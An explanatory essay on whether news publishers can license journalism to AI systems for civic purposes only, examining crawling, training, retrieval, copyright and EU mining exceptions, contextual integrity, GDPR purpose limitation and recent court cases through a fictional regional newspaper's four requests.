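# Licensing news content to AI for civic purposes only, and whether such limits can be enforced

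## What a purpose limit on news for AI would have to do

Technology companies, public bodies and researchers now ask news publishers for journalism to use in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly chatbots and the language models behind them. An editor may be glad when an election guide helps someone find a polling place, but object when a campaign's software turns the same guide into targeted messages. A purpose limit is a term that allows content to be used for some purposes but not others. Such terms existed long before chatbots. Creative Commons, a set of standard free licences, includes versions that allow only non-commercial copying. With AI, there are more steps between an article and its eventual use, and one copy can serve thousands of uses that nobody had in mind when the publisher agreed.

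Publishers are working out their terms now largely because AI answers are starting to replace visits to their sites. In research by the Reuters Institute, a journalism centre at Oxford, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI-generated search answers, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. Some publishers have signed licences, others have sued, and a few have done both. Rob Kelly, who hosts the show Media & the Machine, had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). But Brown, in *Platforms and Publishers*, had already confirmed 100 deals, covering some 704 news brands, in February 2025. The two lists must follow different rules, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the number of deals is growing. Prices vary widely. The trade paper Press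 Gazette lists reported offers from OpenAI of $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024, and a deal worth up to $50 million a year between News Corp and Meta.

Lawsuits have multiplied too. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map on the litigation-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, showed 139 American copyright suits against AI companies on 31 August 2026. The site's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) had shown 65 not quite nine months earlier. Those totals include suits by authors and record labels, and count every filing even if a court later merges it with others. News publishers account for far fewer. *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) put publisher cases at more than a dozen. One case can include many newspapers, though. *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement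 by News Publisher Coalition* (Bryant, 2026) reported a suit that a nationwide coalition of publishers filed in June 2026.

In a closely watched Manhattan case against OpenAI, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). A win for OpenAI on training would weaken American publishers' power to refuse that use under copyright, which would make contracts and access controls more important.

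### From the web page to the answer

An article usually enters an AI system through a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and stores copies. Developers then convert the files, clean them and assemble datasets, making more copies at each step. The U.S. Copyright Office describes these stages in its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cleaning can remove the text that identifies an article's author or owner, a point from the report that the law firm Mishcon de Reya highlights in *US Copyright Office report Part 3 generative AI training*. A note about permitted purposes in the same place would presumably be removed too.

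At the crawling stage, the publisher can decide whether to hand over a page, but it has little idea what the copy is for. The same page might go into a search index, a training set or a chatbot's answer, and the publisher can't tell which unless the company runs a separate, honestly labelled bot for each use.

In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through a model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Afterwards nobody can readily pick a single article out of the weights, though some text can still be recovered. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office stakes out position on use of works for AI training*, the Copyright Office reasoned that if a model can produce a near-copy of an article that isn't in its prompt, the article must exist in the weights in some form.

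The publisher can therefore control training only by agreeing or refusing beforehand. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, describe the choice as one between consenting permanently to every future use of a model and staying out altogether. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI and mostly have music and art in mind, add that a developer can train its next model on text that the first one produced. The original work and its owner's consent then hardly matter.

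Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that gives an existing model a particular skill, subject or style. A developer might fine-tune a general model on ten years of court reporting so that it writes like a court reporter. The publisher is in a somewhat stronger position here, because the dataset is small and deliberately chosen, and the developer knows where it came from. A licence can name the model and its permitted use. But once the model is trained, the publisher again depends on whoever holds the weights to keep to that use.

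Retrieval, unlike training, keeps articles as separate documents. When a user asks a question, the system looks up relevant articles, copies them into the prompt (the text that the model works from) and bases its answer on them. A publisher that supplies articles through a licensed feed can therefore withdraw one, count how often the system fetches it, or charge for each use. If a purpose limit can work at all, it seems most likely to work for retrieval. Licensing deals have also been shifting toward retrieval. By Kelly's count, nearly all the deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent.

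A ban on training alone may not keep a publisher's work out of AI answers. In 2025, lawyers for MediaNews Group, which runs the *Chicago Tribune*, asked Perplexity, an AI search company, for assurances. Perplexity's lawyers replied that the company "does not train any models" on the group's content, but conceded that it might in some cases receive "non-verbatim factual summaries" of it. The *Tribune* sued anyway and alleged that Perplexity's answers contained verbatim copies, according to Press Gazette.

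A licence can require AI answers to include a link or a credit, or cap the length of their quotations. Without a licence, the publisher has to show that an answer copies its writing, and how often that happens is in dispute. OpenAI told Stein's court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That would be about one per 830,000 chats, though the figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and covers only word-for-word copying. Whatever the right figure, most answers probably paraphrase what an article reports.

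### Facts, wording and the ways to refuse

Copyright protects an article's sentences, and its selection and arrangement of facts where these are original, but not the facts themselves. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to a telephone directory and held that a rival publisher could copy the names, towns and numbers. Perplexity replied "You can't copyright facts" when CNN sued it in May 2026.

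Election information, meaning the facts and reporting that voters use, is hard to control through copyright because so much of it is bare fact. Nobody owns the fact that polls close at eight. A reporter's account of why the council moved a polling place is protected, but anyone may repeat the reason the council gave. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls it unclear whether the original writer keeps any rights when a summary blends several sources.

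A retrieval system normally copies an article in order to restate its facts, and the Copyright Office thinks this copying may infringe unless a defence such as fair use covers it. The news publishers in the Manhattan case challenge retrieval as well as training (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). Under copyright, a publisher that wants to restrict factual answers has to object to the copying that produced them, and it can do nothing about a chatbot that got the same fact elsewhere.

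Contracts can reach further, since two parties may agree on almost any restriction, including one on the use of facts, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Some publishers write purpose limits into their websites' terms of use. *US News & World Report* allows reproduction for "non-commercial, personal use" and forbids use "for the development of any software program, model, algorithm", and the same passage names generative AI tools. Whether a crawler's owner has agreed to such terms is a separate legal problem. Signed licences avoid that problem but can be vague. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a deal covers access to articles, training on them, or their use in answers.

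Website signals cost almost nothing. The oldest, robots.txt, is a file where a site's owner lists the pages that bots may fetch, and newer formats let the owner state preferences about training or search. All of them work only if the bot's owner chooses to comply.

Paywalls and blocking software don't depend on AI companies' goodwill, but they can't limit what someone does with a page once they have access to it. They may still matter in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the American rulings as treating the use of a work, the lawfulness of its acquisition and the effect on its market as separate matters. A company that bypassed a paywall could therefore have a legal problem even if training itself were fair use. For that reason, Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, expected evidence of such bypassing to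 strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks.

### Four requests to one newspaper

Suppose a regional newspaper, the fictional *Alder County Courier*, receives four requests in the months before a local election. The example doesn't specify a country, because American and European law give the paper different tools.

The county's election authority is building a voter assistant, a chatbot that will tell residents how to register, where to vote and who is standing, and wants it to retrieve the *Courier*'s election coverage. A university team wants to use the paper's archive to study how local reporting affects turnout, and will fine-tune a small model to sort the articles by topic. A technology company wants to retrieve the election coverage so that its commercial chatbot can answer the same questions as the authority's assistant. A political consultancy wants to fine-tune a model on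 the archive so that it picks up local grievances and turns of phrase, then use it to write messages to persuade voters.

The *Courier* wants to grant the requests from the authority and the university and refuse those from the company and the consultancy. It could define the limit by technical use, by user or by social purpose. A short version of each limit would sort the requests as follows.

| Request | The *Courier*'s wish | "Retrieval but not training" | "Public bodies and universities only" | "Voter information only" |
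|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election authority's assistant | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| University study | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Commercial chatbot | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Consultancy's persuasion model | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Disputed |

"Retrieval but not training" is the easiest rule to write and to check, at least for an engineer with access to the system, but it gets two of the four cases wrong. The authority and the company want to do the same thing with the same articles, and the university and the consultancy are both adjusting a model's weights, so no rule about technique will separate them the way the paper wants.

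The rule about users gets all four right, which is a good argument for it. But it works only as long as the user's identity reliably indicates the purpose, and that can quickly stop being true. The election authority may well hire the technology company to build its assistant. The university may publish its model, as researchers often do, and the consultancy may download it. The rule also excludes a volunteer group that wants to read the voting guide aloud to blind residents, a use the *Courier* would surely welcome.

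So the *Courier* might try to write down what it cares about. "Voter information only" excludes the university, whose study doesn't inform voters, but a second clause could allow research. The commercial chatbot is harder to exclude, because if it correctly tells a resident when the polls close, it has informed a voter as well as the authority's assistant could. The *Courier* can add "non-commercial", but the limit would then depend on who profits rather than on whether the use serves the civic purpose of helping people take part in public life.

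In the consultancy's case, the problem is the word "information". The consultancy might send residents a message saying that their polling place has moved and that a named councillor voted for the move. Both statements are true and the first is useful, but the consultancy would have included the second to turn voters against the councillor. The *Courier* prints such sentences itself, so any test that separates its reporting from the consultancy's message has to consider the sender's aim, or who received the message and why, and neither appears in the text.

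The law sometimes allows a use because of its social purpose. Hutiri and colleagues mention an American exception that allows the use of literary and musical works in services at a place of worship. That limit is workable because anyone in the room can see whether a service is taking place. The operator of a general chatbot has no equivalent check and cannot state one purpose in advance, because users have different purposes. An article that helps a resident choose a candidate may also help a campaign worker.

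A purpose limit on news for AI would need wording that different people apply in the same way, even to borderline messages. It would have to bind anyone who later receives the articles or the model. It would also have to apply while someone can still refuse a use, and give the publisher a way to find out when a user breaks it. Training makes most of this very difficult, while retrieval at least makes it possible to check each request.

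Hutiri and colleagues propose a design for such checks. One software agent works out what the user intends and which works or people the request refers to. Another looks up the owners' conditions, which can include the purpose of the output, in a registry where anything not listed counts as refused. The system generates an output only if the conditions are met. In their example, a user asks for an existing hit sung in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes lets users apply the voice to their own songs but not to other people's, so the system declines.

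Hutiri and colleagues' example is easier to check than the *Courier*'s case because the request names the song and the singer. A question about a candidate's record does not show whether a voter or a consultant typed it, so a consultant who asks what a voter would ask will get the same answer. Hutiri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established how accurately software can verify such conditions, and that users may game the checks.

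## Theories of why purpose should matter: contextual integrity and purpose limitation

The *Alder County Courier* wants to help the election authority and refuse the consultancy, but so far that is only a preference. Anyone can buy the paper, and newspapers don't usually ask customers how they will use it. Justifying a purpose limit requires some reason why the same article can be fine for one person to use and objectionable for another.

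Most of the thinking on why purpose should matter concerns information about people. Philosophers have a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, and European law has a rule called purpose limitation, but neither was made for news.

### Five parameters and a presumption

A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2010) built the theory of contextual integrity on expectations like these in *Privacy in Context*. On this view, people mostly care whether information flows appropriately, which depends on the social context, such as medicine, schooling or politics. Privacy is therefore not a right to control information about oneself or to keep others from it. Contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, according to *The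 Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of it.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). Such conditions include consent, confidence, sale and a judge's warrant. A change in any of the five parameters can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, citizens expect to see how their representatives vote, but they don't expect officials to see how citizens vote.

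Under contextual integrity, a new practice that departs from an established norm is a violation at first sight. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the old norm because established norms usually represent "a settled accommodation of diverse interests". She concedes that critics may find this naive, since some practices survive only because they suit the powerful.

An evaluator can overturn the presumption after weighing who gains and who loses, moral and political values such as fairness and free speech, and, separately, the purposes of the context itself. A leak of medical records embarrasses patients, but it also undermines the purpose of medicine, because other patients may then lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning sometimes justifies disclosure without the patient's consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

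### One interview, three flows

Suppose the *Courier* publishes an interview with a candidate for the county council. She talks mostly about cuts to the bus service, but also mentions that her brother lost his place at an addiction clinic when the evening bus stopped running. The table shows the interview going to the paper's readers, the authority's voter assistant and the consultancy's persuasion model.

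| Parameter | Readers | Voter assistant | Persuasion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The *Courier* | The *Courier*, then the authority | The *Courier*, then the consultancy |
| Recipient | Anyone who reads the paper | The authority, then a resident who asks | The consultancy, then voters it selects |
| Subject | The candidate and her brother | The candidate and her brother | Also the voters whose grievances the consultancy infers |
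| Type of information | A whole interview | Passages that match a question | Patterns of phrasing and grievance across the archive |
| Transmission principle | Open publication, one text for all | On request, with credit to the paper | Unrequested, in messages that vary by voter |

The voter assistant changes four of the five parameters, so the presumption counts against the authority as well as the consultancy. To justify treating them differently, the *Courier* has to argue from the purposes of elections rather than from tradition.

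One of those ends is surely to let voters judge the people who want to govern them. A resident who asks about buses and gets the candidate's own words, with a link to the interview, can judge that candidate better. The use would no longer serve that end if the assistant misquoted the candidate or left out an important qualification.

The consultancy can reply that persuasion is part of elections too, and that a candidate's opponents have always clipped interviews from the local paper. Nissenbaum admits that the purposes of a context are often its most disputed feature. The objection to the persuasion model seems strongest when it rests on the transmission principle. A hostile leaflet that quoted the interview and went to every household would probably satisfy that principle, because the candidate could read it and answer. If the model writes a different message for each household, and only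 some households hear about her brother, she may never find out what she has to answer.

Purpose enters this theory only through the ends of the context, not as one of the five parameters. The parameters alone don't distinguish a consultant who subscribes to the *Courier* from any other reader. Anupam Datta, who helped Nissenbaum formalize the theory, has urged adding use as a sixth parameter because American privacy rules on health and finance refer to it so often. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company forbidden to receive certain data can buy the company that holds it.

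The commercial chatbot is harder to tell apart from the authority's assistant, since it gives the same passages to the same residents. The clearest privacy difference is in how the residents' questions might be used. A question about a candidate is also information about the person who asked it, and a company might keep it to sell advertising. The authority's assistant raises a privacy concern too, because officials who could see which residents ask about which candidates would come uncomfortably close to knowing how those residents will vote.

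### Information that is already public

Nissenbaum (2007) offered contextual integrity as a framework for judging how personal information moves, not as a full definition of privacy. The theory doesn't apply to much of what voters need, such as polling hours, because that information isn't about any person.

The interview does have a subject, but she chose to speak to a reporter and the *Courier* has already published what she said. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) set out this objection in its strongest form and called it the "knock-down" argument. It holds that someone who walks through town in a red sweater has let everybody see it, and that forbidding others to look at the sweater, remember it or talk about it would restrict their freedom for the sake of a trivial fact. American courts have reasoned similarly, for instance when they let police search rubbish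 that a suspect had put out for collection.

Nissenbaum answers that the argument relies on observers being scattered and forgetful. One passer-by notices a man's clothes, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's progress at school, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. A database that joins these observations gives a fuller picture of him than any of the four had. Public records changed in a similar way. When people had to travel to a courthouse and copy files by hand, the effort protected those named in them, even though the files were legally open. Later, in the 2019 article, she compared ten people who glance into a shopping cart on ten occasions with one company that records its contents every time.

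A newspaper archive is like the courthouse in that anyone could read ten years of the *Courier* in the library, but hardly anyone did. A model fine-tuned on all of it could help the consultancy work out things that no single article states, such as which villages still resent which decision. Nissenbaum calls such inference a move up the "data food chain". Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which worked out from ordinary purchases which of its customers were pregnant. She argues that harmless data may need tighter limits because of what analysts can infer from it. By that reasoning, the archive could deserve more protection than any article in it.

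These arguments protect the people in the articles, whose wishes may differ from the publisher's. The candidate may want every chatbot in the country to quote her, including the commercial one that the *Courier* would refuse. Under the theory, the paper's lost income is one interest among several. If she wants the information to flow and voters benefit from it, the theory could easily support the use that the paper opposes.

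Contextual integrity also leaves open who should enforce its judgements, and it gives some reason to doubt that a licence is enough on its own. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that agreements between websites and their users can't replace substantive norms, because nobody understands all the relevant facts when they agree. An interviewee is in a similar position, and the candidate isn't a party to a licence between the *Courier* and an AI company.

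### Purpose limitation for data and for models

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and bars them from later processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can differ from the original if the two are compatible. The organisation itself judges compatibility, using criteria listed in Article 6(4).

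The law assumes that scientific and historical research, archiving in the public interest and statistics are compatible with any original purpose. This probably helps the university's turnout study, but the assumption does not cover informing voters.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that purpose limitation fails once data is used to train a model. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model on recordings of psychiatric patients who volunteered to help research. The model predicts depression or anxiety from a person's voice. The hospital then sells it to an insurer, which uses it on people who apply for a policy by phone. If the hospital trained the model so that its weights contain no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. The GDPR does cover the insurer's use of the model on an applicant, but applicants often have to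 consent or go without insurance. In the 2025 journal version, they call purpose limitation "structurally undermined" by such practices.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose one rule for models and another for datasets. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if an earlier holder had removed all the names. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also propose a duty to assess possible misuse before training. If the assessment found a high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority, which could forbid open release or instead require hosted access. Under hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can check purposes at the moment of use.

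If lawmakers adopted the proposal and it covered news archives, the consultancy would have to show why the *Courier* gathered its material and how campaign messages followed from that purpose, whereas under a licence the *Courier* usually has to discover and prove a breach. The proposal would also close the gap in the rule about users, because the research purpose would still bind the consultancy if it downloaded the university's model.

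Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also want to protect people who never appeared in the training data, such as the insurance applicants. Their approach fits the persuasion model better than contextual integrity does, because most of the voters who receive the model's messages were never in the newspaper.

But a clinical study has a purpose that somebody wrote down in advance, often for an ethics committee. A newspaper's purpose is to inform the public, and almost any use could be said to serve it. A general chatbot has the opposite problem, because its training data comes from countless sources with different purposes. Applied literally, the proposal might stop a developer from building one at all. Some people would welcome that, but it goes much further than stopping an insurer from reusing a hospital's model.

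### When the law restricts the publisher

Data-protection law can also prevent a publisher from granting a licence it wants to grant. In September 2024 the Italian publisher GEDI signed a partnership with OpenAI under which ChatGPT would show GEDI's journalism with credit and links, and the journalism could also help refine OpenAI's products (Digital Watch, *GEDI and OpenAI deal sparks privacy warning in Italy*). On 27 November the Italian data protection authority issued a warning, doubting that the companies had a legal basis for sharing sensitive data and criticising how they informed people and protected people's rights (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation*). GEDI answered that the project had not started and that OpenAI had received no content, Tech Monitor reported. The deal was still suspended when Bouché and Steketee analysed it in *Journalism as Data*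 (2026).

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data. Asking for consent is impractical for an archive that names thousands of people, so GEDI and OpenAI relied on "legitimate interest". Under its three-part test, the company must have a real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

Bouché and Steketee conclude that retrieval can pass the legitimate interest test and that training probably can't. If the aim is to spread news, training isn't necessary, because retrieval does that without storing anyone's details in a model's weights. If the aim is a better general model, training may be necessary, but the interests of the people in the articles outweigh the developer's. The model might repeat details about obscure people for years, the newspaper's later corrections wouldn't reach it, and few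 people who talk to a local reporter expect their details to end up in a model. With retrieval, the publisher can correct or withdraw the article. Some regulators are more lenient. France's accepts that legitimate interest can justify training even when the developer doesn't yet know exactly how it will deploy the model.

Retrieval carries more legal risk for the publisher, though. Bouché and Steketee argue that in a training deal, the publisher is responsible for the data only until it hands the data over. In a retrieval deal, the two companies pursue a shared purpose and are probably joint controllers, so a person harmed by a breach can hold either of them liable for the whole damage.

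The candidate's brother raises a separate problem. The GDPR forbids processing data about health, political opinions and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. One exception covers what people have clearly made public about themselves. That exception probably covers the candidate's politics, but not her brother's addiction, because he never spoke to the paper.

Journalism has its own exemptions, which let the *Courier* print the interview, but they may not cover a licence. The EU's Court of Justice defines journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, even for profit. But the Court refused the exemption to Google's search engine. Bouché and Steketee think a retrieval deal might qualify, especially if editors as well as sales staff shape it, but training would not. Even if a deal qualifies, the result depends on the country.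 Dutch law still requires a legal basis for journalistic work, some German states waive that requirement, and Italy seems to keep both it and the duty to inform people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating explicitly that legitimate interest can cover AI development. Bouché and Steketee expect this to change little, because the necessity and balancing tests would remain.

If this reading is right, European law roughly allows retrieval but not training. That fits the *Courier*'s wishes badly, though research privileges may help the university. The limit protects the people in the archive, so the *Courier* cannot change it by giving permission.

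### The freedom to learn

Some people reject purpose limits on published work altogether. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, argues that crawling the web to train AI falls under the freedom to learn and use information, and that letting models "read" what is online is part of an open internet. It considers training generally fair use, but accepts that a model that reproduces memorised articles may infringe copyright and that AI threatens publishers' income.

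Much ordinary practice supports the argument. An opponent who reads the interview to find weak points has as much right to it as an undecided voter. Copyright mostly doesn't restrict readers' purposes, though some of its exceptions depend on them. Journalists also benefit from this, since they quote documents whose owners would refuse permission if they could. The *Courier* would hardly accept a rule that let it use council reports only for coverage the council thought constructive. Public Knowledge warns that weaker fair use could hurt the press.

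Refusals can also affect people whom publishers never meant to refuse. Public Knowledge notes that some publishers have blocked the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because AI companies might collect articles from it. As a result, historians also lose access to those pages.

One reply is that equal freedom to learn is worth far more to some users than to others. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026), a paper on a new data licence, criticises standard open licences for treating all users as equally able to benefit from what is shared. It cites version 3 of the GPL, a widely used open software licence, which added terms against manufacturers using hardware locks to stop device owners from running modified versions of openly licensed programs. The criticism is fair when applied to large AI companies, but it supports limits based on a user's power rather than purpose. A two-person consultancy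 with a free model and a laptop has very little power, yet it could do more damage to a county election than a technology company whose chatbot answers questions about buses.

The freedom to learn gives the consultancy a strong claim to read the *Courier* and use the facts in it, but a much weaker claim to have the paper supply a clean, searchable copy of ten years of articles. Refusing to supply that copy takes away nothing the consultancy had as a reader, whereas a rule about what it may do with articles it has lawfully read does restrict its freedom.

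A newspaper can abuse even the power to refuse to supply its content. The university wants to know how local reporting affects turnout, and it might find that the *Courier*'s coverage reduces it. If the paper could choose freely among purposes, it could refuse the study for that reason.

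## What copyright statutes let a publisher permit and refuse

EU copyright law gives universities a right to analyse newspapers that they can lawfully read, so the *Courier* could not block the turnout study just because it feared the findings. Outside the EU, the paper would have more power to refuse in some countries and much less in others.

Copyright lets an owner forbid copying, with statutory exceptions for particular uses. An owner can permit any use that it could forbid, so copyright law almost never stops the *Courier* from licensing its content to the election authority. Countries differ on which of the paper's refusals their courts would enforce, and on whether the paper can refuse one purpose while allowing another.

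### Mining for research and mining for anything else

The EU's main rules are in a 2019 copyright directive, which each member state had to turn into national law. They cover text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information" such as patterns and trends.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. A publisher cannot opt out. Article 7(1) makes any contract term that conflicts with this right unenforceable (known as contract override), so a no-mining clause in the university's subscription would have no effect. The publisher may still protect its servers, for example by slowing a bot that threatens to overload them.

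To qualify, an organisation has to be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results. The university qualifies, but the consultancy doesn't, even if it calls its work research. The law limits both user and purpose, much like the licence the *Courier* wants, but legislators wrote it to take a choice away from publishers.

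The exception covers the university's copying but doesn't determine what others may do with the finished model. If the university publishes it, copyright can restrict the consultancy's download only if the weights contain recognisable parts of the articles. In November 2025, a Munich court found such copies in OpenAI models that had memorised song lyrics, in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA. A small model that sorts articles by topic probably memorises very little.

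Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online. This rights reservation is often called an opt-out. A newspaper that does nothing allows commercial mining by default, so the consultancy may fine-tune on its open archive. But Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that Article 7(1) doesn't stop contracts from overriding Article 4. A publisher can therefore forbid commercial mining by contract, but not a university's mining for scientific research.

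Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind most chatbots, to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, so a publisher doesn't depend only on its own lawsuit. This duty probably doesn't apply to the consultancy. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on one newspaper's archive would use far less.

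### Whether a reservation can name a purpose

Article 4 does not require a publisher to reserve all mining or none, and many websites already reserve only some of it. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Of the sites that opted out, 93 percent in the Czech Republic and 86 percent in Slovakia refused only training. In the other three countries the share was between 45 and 75 percent, because many sites also blocked AI search and assistants.

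These are limits by technique, and limits of that kind gave the wrong result for two of the *Courier*'s four requests. A limit by social purpose, such as "mining for voter information only", must meet rules on form that differ by country. German law makes a reservation for online works effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, and the Czech and Hungarian laws also call for machine-readable means. Slovakia's text has no rule on form, although Slovak courts have to read it in line with the directive. An ordinary sentence on a web page might therefore be enough in Slovakia but not in Germany.

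In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of images and captions for AI training. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency's website, where the terms of use forbade automated access. The regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 and remarked in passing that a reservation of rights in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, called that view contrary to the directive's preamble.

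The higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It said it was disputed whether a reservation in ordinary language is enough. It treated the machine-readability requirement as open to any technology and mentioned robots.txt among the forms under discussion. But it held that the reservation had to be readable by the machines of the time, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could act on the agency's terms. By that reasoning, the same words might be a valid reservation against copying in 2026, since language models now read ordinary prose. The court also credited the agency's reservation to the photographer, which matters for newspapers whose syndication partners or web hosts set the signals. According to Lawenda, it is still unsettled whether a web host's default setting counts as the publisher's own decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled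 a hearing for 3 September 2026 and had not decided the case by October.

Even a crawler that can interpret "voter information only" often cannot apply it, because it collects pages for a company that has not yet decided how to use them. If a court found the wording ineffective, the exception would apply and the consultancy could mine the archive freely. It seems safer for the *Courier* to reserve all mining in a simple, machine-readable form and then license the purposes it likes one at a time. A 2024 Amsterdam judgment about a news-monitoring service supports this approach, since the court found a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers insufficient.

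This approach works, but it moves the purpose limit out of copyright law and into a contract with each licensee. It also shuts out people who would never ask for permission, such as the volunteers who want to use a commercial AI service to read the voting guide to blind residents.

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the European Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols for reserving rights, but it had not published the list by October 2026. Under its code of practice for model providers, reservations made in other appropriate forms remain effective.

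### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Retrieval raises a different problem from training, and the EU's highest court is now considering it for the first time. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that fetches web pages to answer questions about the news. The publisher relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which lets EU publishers control how internet services use their publications online. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), it doesn't claim copyright in the articles. This right is narrower than copyright in some ways. It doesn't cover facts, links or very short extracts, and it lasts only about two years, so most of a ten-year archive falls outside it.

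The publisher's main example is an article of 21 July 2023 on a website about Lake Balaton. A Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, something he had dreamed of for more than 20 years. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. The chatbot described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and reported that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, so the invention doesn't even agree with itself.)

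The Hungarian court's request to the Court of Justice of the European Union described a dispute over chatbot text "partially identical" to a publisher's website, according to the Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) reported a six-hour hearing, after which the case went to Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. An Advocate General proposes a ruling to the judges, who often follow the advice but don't have to.

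In his opinion of 3 November 2026, the Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because Article 15 covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless said that training on protected works generally falls under the mining exception in Article 4. He added that his views on these hypothetical matters were sometimes only provisional, and he reserved the right to refine them (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

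Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that a developer relying on the exception may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection, and must honour reservations. The Advocate General accepted robots.txt as a common way to make a reservation. He also accepted Google-Extended, a label that site owners can put in that file to keep their pages out of Gemini's training without leaving Google's search results. This seems to settle, as far as an opinion can, that a reservation may refuse one technical use and allow another. He would also accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which goes further than the Hamburg court needed to.

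Publishers can consult the training data summaries that the AI Act requires to find out whether developers comply. These may not help a small newspaper much, because the Commission's template asks large developers to list only the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content.

Retrieval, by contrast, is an online use, so Article 15 applies to it. In the Advocate General's view, the right protects only the investment in producing a publication, so anyone may repeat the facts. A chatbot infringes if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting past a paywall or another effective barrier to scraping. It also infringes if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where a reader no longer needs the original, so paraphrase is not an automatic defence. If such answers appear systematically, the chatbot also makes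 the publication available to the public, which is a separate infringement. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

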